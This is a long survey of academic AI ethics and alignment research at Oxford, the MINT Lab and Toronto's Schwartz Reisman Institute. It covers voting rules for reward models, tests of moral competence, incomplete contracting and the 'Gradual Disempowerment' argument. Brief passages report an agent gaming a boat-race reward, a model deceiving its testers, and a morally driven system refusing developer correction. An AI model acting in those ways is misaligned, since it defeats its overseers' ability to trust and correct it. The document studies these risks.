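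In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published the most famous result in social choice theory, which concerns rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, always produce a complete and consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. To avoid dictatorship, developers therefore have to give up at least one condition, usually the last.

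The choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The majorities again form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

| Rule | Procedure | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
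| Instant runoff | Eliminate C, which has the fewest first places, and transfer its votes: A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B | B |

They propose making the choice of rule explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and a voting rule combines the rankings before anyone trains the reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how people with various characteristics would rate an answer, apply it to a simulated population that represents everyone affected, and combine the predicted ratings. In a more radical version, a simulated vote takes place every time a user asks a question. The vote could also pick several winners, which the chatbot would present as a list of typical answers.

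They also warn that a vote can go wrong. If 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly and the Indian restaurant will win with 48 percent. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in training. People may also exaggerate their ratings. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median would stay at 6.

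The position paper includes no experiments and does not recommend one particular voting rule. It makes a strong case that developers are already running a kind of election, but it does not show that a better voting rule would make a model noticeably safer or fairer in practice.

### What researchers have tried since

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed, much of it mathematical. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. It therefore favors answers that few people strongly dislike over answers with intense but narrower support. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking, as Conitzer and colleagues feared. One repair gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but developers must then decide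 what counts as close.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. They score all answers with the same limited set of parameters, so adjusting these to fit one comparison changes the scores of answers in other comparisons. Even when every annotator prefers one answer, some simple reward models can give the other a higher score after training.

Asking each person for only one comparison also prevents developers from distinguishing a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is deeply divided. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to tell them apart, and this is an easy change to make.

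Other researchers have dropped the single score. A maximal lottery chooses among the answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice or mixture of answers would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the tax example, each answer gets a probability of one third. For the 23 voters, the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C, so the winner of the Borda count becomes the least likely choice. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself. The lottery represents disagreement more accurately than a single score, but two users with the same problem may get opposite advice.

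### Tasioulas's case against relying on preferences

These refinements all concern how to combine preferences. Tasioulas had argued in 2022 that preferences are the wrong foundation for the ethics of AI, however they are combined. His main target was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later co-wrote the social choice paper. Tasioulas reads Russell as holding, in his book *Human Compatible*, that the right action is whatever most satisfies human preferences. Tasioulas thinks this view comes naturally to scientists used to data and optimization, and that many of them hold it without realizing how contestable it is.

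His first objection is that adding up preferences can override rights. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat Christians, their combined preferences could outweigh the victims' preference to stay alive. Preferences may also be racist, sexist or based on false beliefs, and oppressed people may have learned to want very little. Ethics has to ask what people ought to prefer, so it cannot treat their existing preferences as the final measure of value.

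Conitzer and colleagues are not committed to Russell's view, since many voting rules ignore how strongly people feel and do not maximize anything. They also suggest letting ethical principles act as the voters. But a fair voting rule can still produce a decision that violates a minority's rights. The natural remedy is to rule out some options before the vote, as constitutions do. This would handle the lions example, but people also disagree about which rights to protect, and someone would have to settle that first.

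Tasioulas values human rights as limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a greater overall good, but he denies that they can be the whole of AI ethics, because AI also damages the environment and because values such as mercy and solidarity matter even though nobody has a right to them. He proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognizes many values. Some of these can't be measured on a common scale, so a decision may have several acceptable options and no optimum for an algorithm to find.

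He also thinks it matters how people reach a decision. A cancer patient may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. A machine might pass less biased criminal sentences than a judge, but the defendant would lose the chance to answer to a fellow citizen who can be held accountable. Participation also has value of its own. Work and democratic politics are part of a good life, and a government could not replace them by putting a happiness drug in the water supply.

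This last point is an objection to simulated voting in particular, because even if a model correctly predicted how a representative population would vote, nobody would have taken part. Real juries would answer the objection better, but they would cost more.

Tasioulas's view gives developers little guidance. He suggests that people make the choices between values with no common scale, which is reasonable for judges or for someone choosing a career. But a chatbot has to answer a question about tax fraud within seconds, and even refusing to advise is one of the options the three people disagreed on. Its developers need some procedure for settling such cases in advance, which the social choice theorists are trying to supply.

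### The lab and the fellowships

The institute has since added two initiatives that bring in people from outside philosophy. Koralus started the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in 2024 with money from the Cosmos Institute, which the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded (Daily Nous, *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford*, 2024). The lab aims to turn philosophical ideas about reason, agency and autonomy into open-source software. One project is a program that models Koralus's theory of human reasoning, and another tests whether language models make the same reasoning mistakes as people.

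Some of the lab's associates work on alignment. According to the HAI Lab, Zhonghao He is designing a training method for cases where an AI system itself changes people's preferences. This is a problem for any voting rule, because a system could win more votes by changing voters' preferences. Zhonghao He and another associate, Tianyi Qiu, hope to use reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Joel Lehman, formerly of OpenAI, lists AI safety as an interest. But many of the associates work or study elsewhere, including at Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and Zhonghao He was about to start a doctorate at Johns Hopkins. Their work is therefore better evidence of whom the lab talks to than of what the institute funds.

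The five-year Accelerator Fellowship Programme began in March 2025 with funding from the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) lists bias, privacy, accountability and transparency as the problems to address. The first four fellows were Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI systems; Alondra Nelson, a science policy scholar; and the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Cass Sunstein.

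By late October 2026, the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows* list had 15 people, including seven current senior fellows. One of them was Russell, now president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and among the best-known scientists to warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. The others included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the artist Mat Dryhurst. Tang's subject is listed as digital democracy, but no project is listed for Russell.

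The terms of the open fellowships limit how much the programme can change the institute. After School Africa's *Accelerator Fellowship Programme 2026 at University of Oxford* describes appointments of 6 or 12 months, which fellows may hold remotely. Opportunities for Africans reproduced an earlier call, whose themes were law and policy, creativity, care and health, and "AI and Humanity". A project on alignment might fit under the last of these, but alignment was not itself a listed theme.

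Russell's arrival is the best sign so far that the institute is moving towards safety, but it is a weak one, because an institute that wanted to change direction could have used a permanent post or several postdoctoral fellowships to do so. Among the permanent philosophers, Raphaël Millière is probably the closest to safety. He studies what AI systems can and cannot do, and safety researchers need that work whatever its original purpose. The institute held its first summit, on human rights, in October 2026, the same month that Russell's name appeared among the fellows.

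## Canberra and Washington: the MINT Lab

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab devotes a larger share of its publications to alignment than Oxford's institute does, but began doing so only recently. Its research has followed the interests of its director, Seth Lazar, and the lab moved with him from Canberra to Washington.

### Origin, grants and move

Lazar first worked on the ethics of war and risk. At the Australian National University (ANU) he led Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project on the ethics of AI, and the MINT Lab grew out of it. The lab opened in April 2022. These are the largest grants for which the MINT Lab gives amounts:

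| Funder | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$1 million | Language model agents and their effects on society |
| Australian Research Council | A$1 million | A fellowship for Lazar on the political philosophy of AI |
| Australian Research Council, the insurer IAG and ANU | A$945,000 | Socially responsible insurance |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$480,000 | Sociotechnical AI safety |

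Only the Survival and Flourishing grant is explicitly for safety. Smaller sums include US$50,000 for work on a "moral conscience" for AI agents, and OpenAI helped pay for the lab's tests of moral competence.

Sources disagree about when the lab moved to Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy in Washington. The news list on the MINT Lab's home page, as archived in March 2026, lists the move under January 2025. But Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy*, from June 2026, says Lazar has accepted a senior offer and will start that autumn.

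The January date is probably wrong. The same news list dates Lazar's essay on extinction risk to January 2023 and his advisory post at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute to January 2024. The essay came out on May 30, 2023, and the Knight Institute (2024) announced the post on August 2. The list may default to January when no month is entered. Lab papers from June 2025 still give ANU addresses. Most likely the lab adopted the Johns Hopkins name by early 2026 and Lazar took up his post there in full that autumn. In late October Weinberg listed Lazar under Johns Hopkins alone, as executive editor of a new annual series, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, with a conference in Washington.

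What remains in Canberra is less clear. In March 2026 the lab's home page still described Lazar as a professor at ANU as well, but Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Seth Lazar* lists the ANU post as a past one. A lab paper published in July 2026 gives ANU addresses for four of its five authors, though these may date from a year earlier. The home page gives no locations for the team and mentions no Canberra branch. Some staff may stay until the Australian grants run out. Job applicants may want to ask which university would issue the contract.

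### What the 30 publications are about

The same home page lists 30 publications from September 2021 to February 2026. Applying the classification rule to their titles and one-line summaries gives this result:

| Class | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status of AI | 0 | |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | Military AI cyber agents |
| Alignment | 4 | Contractualism as a guide to alignment; moral disagreement and the limits of alignment; two papers on testing moral competence |
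| Near-term AI ethics | 23 | Algorithmic power, explanation, recommendation, democracy, AI agents in the economy |
| Other philosophy | 2 | Engineering simulations; moral agency without consciousness |

The strict count is 5/30, or 17 percent, against 3 percent at Oxford.

Four of the near-term items are borderline. One is about infrastructure outside the model that would make AI agents safer. Another is about the resilience of democracy, whose collapse would harm a whole society. "Frontier AI Ethics" connects present harms with existential risk, and a paper on open models is about systems that anyone can download and misuse. Including these four brings the generous count to 9 of 30, or 30 percent. The count excludes "Anticipatory AI Ethics" because looking ahead does not by itself make a paper about catastrophe.

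The two papers on moral competence are the most debatable part of the strict count, since they test whether a model recognizes moral reasons, not whether it does what anyone intended. One of them appeared in a conference track on alignment, which favors including it, but the same researchers left papers that only measured alignment out of their own survey. Treating both papers as borderline would give a strict count of 10 percent and leave the generous count unchanged.

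The papers' dates matter more than any of these decisions. None of the 12 items from before 2025 is mainly about catastrophic risk or alignment, compared with 5 of the 18 (28 percent) from 2025 onward.

The early papers are about the power that companies and governments exercise through software. In 2021 Lazar and Claire Benn asked what makes targeted advertising and automated recommendation objectionable. *Governing the Algorithmic City* argues that such power need not be eliminated if the people who use it have the authority to do so, pursue justified ends and follow legitimate procedures. Other early papers ask whether automated decisions must be explained. Lazar derives duties to explain them from democratic legitimacy, whereas Karlan and Kugelberg challenge the idea that individuals have a right to an explanation. Both views could be correct if officials owe the explanation to the public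 as a whole.

From 2024 the lab turned to agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act for someone, for example by buying things. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar argue that users, rather than platform companies, should control these agents. An "agent advocate" could defend its user against surveillance, coordinate with other users' agents, and decide whether an article is worth its price. This would shift power towards users, but the advocates would often still depend on models from a few large companies, and an agent loyal to its user would not protect third parties whom the user wants to harm.

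Lazar recognizes a wider version of this problem in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, an overview of the lab's work. Reducing the risks of powerful AI gives governments a reason to centralize authority, and they might be able to avoid the worst outcomes only by undermining liberal democracy. Lazar wants an economy of agents that is both decentralized and safe. Whether it can be both is an open question, since a regulator can inspect five companies much more easily than millions of privately controlled agents.

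The newest theme is political philosophy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The theme covers what people would then owe each other and whether anyone should build such systems at all. The publication list does not yet reflect how the lab now divides its time. MINT Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action*, a plan for 2026 to 2028, allots 70 percent of the effort to normative competence, 20 percent to the governance of agents, and 10 percent to philosophy after AGI. If the lab keeps to this plan, its next 30 papers should have a much higher strict count than the last 30.

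### Sociotechnical AI safety

In 2023, Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an article in *Science* about who sets the priorities for AI safety, *AI safety on whose terms?* They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda could not answer critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers.

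MINT Lab's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* contrasts the sociotechnical approach with a narrow technical one. If a chatbot gave someone instructions for making a poison, an engineer would try to train it to refuse. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why the company released it before the tests were finished, whether anyone outside the company could have delayed the release, and who is accountable for the result.

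The lab has promoted the approach mainly through meetings. In November 2023 it held a two-day workshop with two Stanford centers to bring safety researchers into conversation with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested that the public needs to see more of how companies develop models to know where to intervene, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Lazar concluded that setting goals such as safety requires deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, a paper that builds on the *Science* article, lists research areas where it finds the two communities want much the same outcomes.

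Many dangers do seem to come from institutions. But the claim that *only* this approach can limit them is too strong if it means that technical problems depend on social ones. A company with excellent incentives and strict regulators could still train a model that deceives its testers, and someone would have to work out how to detect the deception. If the claim means only that technical work is not enough, few safety researchers would disagree.

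The label also covers a wide range of work. Lazar's 2024–25 project at the Knight Institute was meant to build up sociotechnical AI safety, and it mainly produced a collection of essays on AI and democratic freedoms. Those essays fit the approach, which includes the study of power, but a funder who expects "AI safety" to mean work on loss of control should ask to see the list of papers.

### Lazar's argument about catastrophic risk

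Participants in the lab's March 2024 workshop in Canberra asked how seriously to take catastrophic risks from AI and how to weigh them against more predictable ones, according to ANU's *Colloquium on AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The speakers were Lazar, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and David Thorstad. Thorstad, a lab affiliate, has argued that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence rest on poorly supported assumptions.

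Lazar gave much the same talk at several universities that spring, including one in Hong Kong. Lazar (2024), in *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some risks come from existing AI systems and incremental improvements on them. Others depend on a significant scientific breakthrough.
2. People must understand a technology before they can reduce its risks without excessive cost.
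3. Researchers can study existing systems, but they do not yet understand systems that depend on a future breakthrough.
4. When money and attention are limited, they should go first to risks that people can reduce at reasonable cost.
5. So risks from existing systems and their near successors should come first, whether or not they have the higher stakes.
6. Other risks still deserve attention, and the most prudent way to prepare for them is to build resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows.

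Steps 3 and 4 are implicit in the abstract of the talk, but the conclusion needs them.

Lazar puts existing systems first but also takes catastrophic risks seriously. According to an audience member's notes in Higher Education Whisperer's *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lazar counted new chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the feasible catastrophic risks. Lazar also thought that regulation could address current and catastrophic risks together, and suggested that Australia fund an AI safety institute.

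In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), mainly that other risks were more urgent. They wrote that a malicious or reckless person using AI would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also suspected that the rules industry leaders wanted would strengthen those leaders' own power. By 2024 Lazar's argument relied less on urgency and more on understanding. This improved the argument, which no longer depended on a forecast of when dangerous systems would arrive.

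The case for waiting until future systems can be understood still depends on having enough time to act afterwards, which people who want to act earlier can dispute. Suppose a treaty takes six years to negotiate and enforce, and a dangerous system follows two years after the breakthrough that makes it possible. Governments that wait to understand the breakthrough will be four years late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that institutions may improve and still fall behind the problems they face. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio draws on decision theory in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) to argue that deep uncertainty about extreme risks calls for humility and precaution. On this view, ignorance of future systems is a reason to act now, especially since nobody could learn from an extinction.

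Precaution doesn't determine how much to sacrifice, however, and early measures can also do harm, for instance by entrenching a few companies. The reply works best for measures that impose little burden and don't require knowing how a future system will work, such as making companies report large training runs. Lazar could accept many of these as part of building resilient institutions. The disagreement is mainly about more burdensome measures, such as a long moratorium, where step 2 still has some force.

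The line in step 1 has also moved since 2024. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, which refers to the Hugging Face incident, Lazar writes that AGI as measured by behavior is "very close" and that surprisingly few barriers may remain between AI that does science and autonomous superintelligence. Lazar also tells readers not to downplay the possibility that AGI kills everyone. If incremental improvements can lead that far, the 2024 argument now implies that many of the risks it set aside should get priority.

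Yet the lab publishes little on extinction. Lazar thinks preventing it through governance is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, which is "not so interesting for a philosopher", whereas he finds technical alignment very interesting. A low count of papers on catastrophic risk is therefore weak evidence of how worried a center's director is.

The exception on the list is a short workshop paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar 2025). Dubber and Lazar attribute the risk to loss of control over fully autonomous cyberweapons, a danger they think both AI risk advocates and military ethicists have neglected. They recommend limits on proliferation, research on defense, and backup systems for essential services. The paper fits Lazar's priorities well, since it deals with a danger that could come from extensions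 of existing technology.

### Normative competence

Normative competence is the ability to recognize and act on reasons. It includes moral competence, which concerns moral reasons. To be morally competent, an AI agent that manages a landlord's email would need to notice that a tenant asking about a broken heater has mentioned a newborn baby, see why that matters, and change its plans.

The lab concentrates on four properties of good reasoning, on the grounds that reasonable people disagree about verdicts but less about these:

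| Property | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Notice what matters |
| Grounding | Connect features of the case to reasons |
| Justification | Turn the reasons into a verdict |
| Coherence | Make judgments that fit together |

Lazar defines an aligned AI system as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, whereas the usual definition refers to what people intend. By his definition, the warlord's obedient system is misaligned because it ignores strong reasons not to kill. But a system that acts on moral reasons as it sees them may also refuse a correction from its developers when it thinks they are wrong. That refusal could be very dangerous if the system's moral judgment is poor, so its judgment has to be tested before it is trusted.

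### Testing whether models notice what matters

The lab's main experiments compare language models with people. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, begin with three faults in earlier tests:

- The tests use neat cases that leave out irrelevant detail and use words like "steal", so the writer has already picked out what matters.
- They check whether a model predicts people's verdicts. A model that predicted people's answers in arithmetic would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.
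- They rarely check whether a model knows when it needs more information.

For the first experiment, the team took 12 cases from four published collections and gave them to six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. For each case, the models listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and said what other information would be useful. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions, and the team kept the best human answer to each case.

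Another 590 people then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into scores, as it does in reward model training.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, which the models could not have seen in training. The team chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to pick the best 12. The cases now mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The team also recruited 12 professional philosophers to answer the cases, and 586 new raters compared the answers.

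The table shows the chance that a rater would prefer a system's answer to the public's, based on the scores for identifying relevant features. A chance of 50 percent would mean an even match.

| System | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
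| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. On the new cases, Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighting the features, but no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Kilov and colleagues infer that earlier tests overestimate moral competence because they don't require the model to do the hardest part, which is picking out the morally relevant details.

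The result is suggestive, but the effect is smaller than the word "reversal" implies. Even Claude, which did worst, would have won about two comparisons in five. The later experiment also used new cases without the moral language, and most of its raters lived in Britain instead of North America. Any of these changes might explain part of the drop. GPT-4o, which rewrote the cases, may also have interpreted its own prose more easily.

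The philosophers did no better than the public on any task, although the team had expected them to. Training in moral philosophy may not help people notice what matters in everyday disputes. But the raters were also members of the public, working without an answer key, and they may have rated clear style above subtle points. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the ratings. If lay raters cannot recognize expert reasoning, that is a problem for the method, because they are then also poor judges of whether a model has it.

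*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to avoid such comparisons by testing structural conditions for competence before anyone decides which values a model should have. Researchers then do not have to choose the right humans to compare the model with. However, structure alone cannot show that a model's values are good, since a consistently cruel agent might also have orderly commitments.

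### What a better test would need

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) show how common the faults are by surveying 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 75 percent compared the models' answers with ones presumed correct. Fewer than half asked models to justify their verdicts. Only 3 tested whether models could identify when they needed more information, and by the survey's count just one gave models raw information from which to pick out what mattered.

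Their main addition is an account of what to measure instead of correct answers. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and combining their verdicts runs into the difficulties that social choice theorists have found in alignment. So Snoswell and colleagues suggest asking whether a model is reasonable, as people ask of one another. A reasonable agent:

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
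- supports them with adequate reasons,
- treats similar cases alike, and
- makes understandable mistakes.

People could predict such an agent and cooperate with it even when they disagreed with it. The researchers also want evidence that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict, because a model could decide on other grounds and write an excellent justification afterwards. None of the 69 papers checked for this.

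The "acceptable range" brings back some of the problem they wanted to avoid, because somebody has to decide where it ends. That is easier than ranking every answer, since almost everyone can agree that some verdicts are monstrous. The limit will be hardest to set on subjects such as abortion or eating meat, where each side may think the other's view falls outside the range.

Later models have already surpassed the scores in these experiments. Lazar now thinks a current model will analyze any moral problem at least as well as a human expert. He thinks models lack coherence across many judgments and do not consistently act on what they understand. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review on the lab's website, reports older evidence of the same weakness. Other researchers found that the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract explained at most 10 percent of the variation in their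 judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

The lab's current projects follow from this diagnosis and include tests of models on video, insurance claims and military targeting decisions, and a study of whether alignment training damages moral reasoning. The lab also plans to test conduct directly, which none of the questionnaires could do, by putting agents into simulated groups where incoherent judgments would make an agent useless as a partner.

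## Toronto: the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Artificial Consciousness Initiative

Lawyers and computer scientists have held the leading posts at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and philosophers from other departments take part. The MINT Lab, by contrast, is led by a philosopher and employs an engineer. Toronto's philosophers did not announce their own center, the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, until October 2026.

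### The gift, the leaders and the fellows

In 2019 Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the University of Toronto $100 million, then the largest donation in its history, according to the university's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019). The university's *The Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman Foundation* describes the gift as mainly a contribution to a 750,000-square-foot innovation centre, though it also supported the institute's launch. As in Oxford, the size of the gift is a poor guide to the institute's own budget.

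The institute's first director was Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. Her successor, David Lie, works on computer security. The associate director, Sheila McIlraith, is a computer scientist, as are David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, who hold Schwartz Reisman chairs. The institute also has faculty, postdoctoral and graduate fellows. Two postdoc positions advertised on its website, both for Hadfield's research on how groups form and follow norms, required a doctorate in a computational discipline, which few philosophers have.

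The computer scientists take philosophy seriously. At a panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*, Grosse said that early reasoning about AI risk came from philosophy, not from science fiction as many people think. People relied on thought experiments because the systems did not yet exist to test. He also said that it would take new research to show that a model with potentially catastrophic capabilities was safe, because a developer's word was not enough.

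Karina Vold, a philosopher and one of the institute's research leads, began working on AI at Cambridge in 2017 and is now an assistant professor in Toronto's philosophy department and its institute for the history and philosophy of science, according to the University of Toronto. In the Future of Life Institute's *Karina Vold*, she lists long-term risks from advanced AI among her interests, along with AI's effects on how people think and make decisions. She also co-leads a three-year, US$3.6 million project with the institute's Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay of Purdue University on how AI systems could support people's long-term well-being and not just satisfy users in the moment. Many papers from such a project would probably count as alignment research, because they would address which of a user's interests a system should serve.

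### Forty-four papers at two conferences

In 2026 the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced 24 papers and seven position papers at ICML, a machine learning conference, and 13 papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Position papers, such as the one by Conitzer and others on social choice, argue for a view, so they are the easiest way for a philosopher to publish at ICML.

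The conference where a paper appeared is a poor guide to whether it concerns safety. Counting all the ICML papers as safety and all the FAccT papers as near-term ethics would put 31 of the 44, or 70 percent, under safety. But the ICML papers cover machine learning theory, clinical AI and legal compliance as well as AI safety, and a better method for reading hospital scans would not belong even in the generous count. This approach would also leave out the FAccT papers on alignment. Conferences choose papers by method and quality as well as by subject, and researchers often submit to whichever conference has the next deadline.

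The figures show that the institute does both kinds of research. Its near-term work extends well beyond computer science. At the 2026 meeting of 4S, a society for science and technology studies, 22 members presented work on subjects such as care, labor and surveillance. A strict count, however, would require classifying the papers one by one. The totals also don't show how many of the 44 papers had a philosopher among their authors, but the authors' departments would.

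### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Hadfield came to alignment through contract law. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, and their contract would ideally specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this ideal with a reward function, the rule that gives an AI system points for its actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score higher by circling the targets and never finishing.

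Contracts have gaps for reasons that also apply to rewards:

- People cannot foresee everything, and designers overlook side effects.
- Covering more cases costs time and money, both for lawyers and for engineers.
- Courts cannot enforce terms they have no way to verify. Similarly, designers cannot use a reward that no known method can teach a system to follow.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, so researchers should design systems that work well despite them.

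Economists have found that measuring performance more precisely can make it worse. If a school pays teachers by test results, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, if courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward, the designer of a self-driving car might do well to weaken the reward for speed.

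The central example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot gets no reward for avoiding the vase, so it knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because custom and law fill in what the contract leaves out. A mover who broke the vase might lose money, damage their reputation or feel guilty.

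Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need a similar link to norms outside the reward function. In their view, the robot needs a way to find out which norms apply, rather than having one community's rules programmed into it, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, people may not care whether the vase breaks, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

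This account persuasively explains why adding more rules will not be enough. But the mover knows the norm and has a reason to obey it, while an AI system could have the knowledge without the motive. If Lazar is right that current models analyze moral problems well but do not consistently act on their analysis, the motive is probably now harder to give an AI system than the knowledge.

Hadfield wrote the article while at the University of Southern California, so it does not count as Toronto work. The institute later took up the theme through her research on norms and a 2021 conference on "human and machine normativity".

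### Gradual disempowerment

Courts and customs can fill gaps in a robot's instructions only if they continue to serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could stop them from serving people even without a sudden takeover. Duvenaud is the only one of the paper's six authors from Toronto, so the university would get a sixth of the credit if it were split evenly. Under the classification rule, the paper counts as work on catastrophic risk.

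They use "alignment" for how far any system, including a market or a government, gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
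3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful conduct, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Each system affects the others, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses elsewhere.
6. If the losses accumulate, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs. That would be an existential catastrophe.

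| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy | Companies employ AI instead, and households have less to spend | Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion |
| State | It depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the policing and fighting | Governments gain more control over jobs, income and information |
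| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | AI systems produce ideas and pass them on to each other | People grow used to leaving decisions to AI |

Taxes are the clearest example of the third step. A government that relies on income tax loses money when its workers are badly educated or ill. If it could rely on taxes from data centers instead, it could neglect schools and hospitals without losing much revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

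The government could preserve consumers' spending power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be relying on the state to correct the economy just as their influence over the state weakened.

People might not notice the danger in time, because life could improve for years. In a simple model that the paper adapts from economists, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People might also remain rich while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

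### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that machines have displaced workers for two centuries and most people are better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate, and AI may eventually do both. Their reply depends on this forecast, and the third step fails if people remain better at enough valuable work or if customers prefer to buy it from other people.

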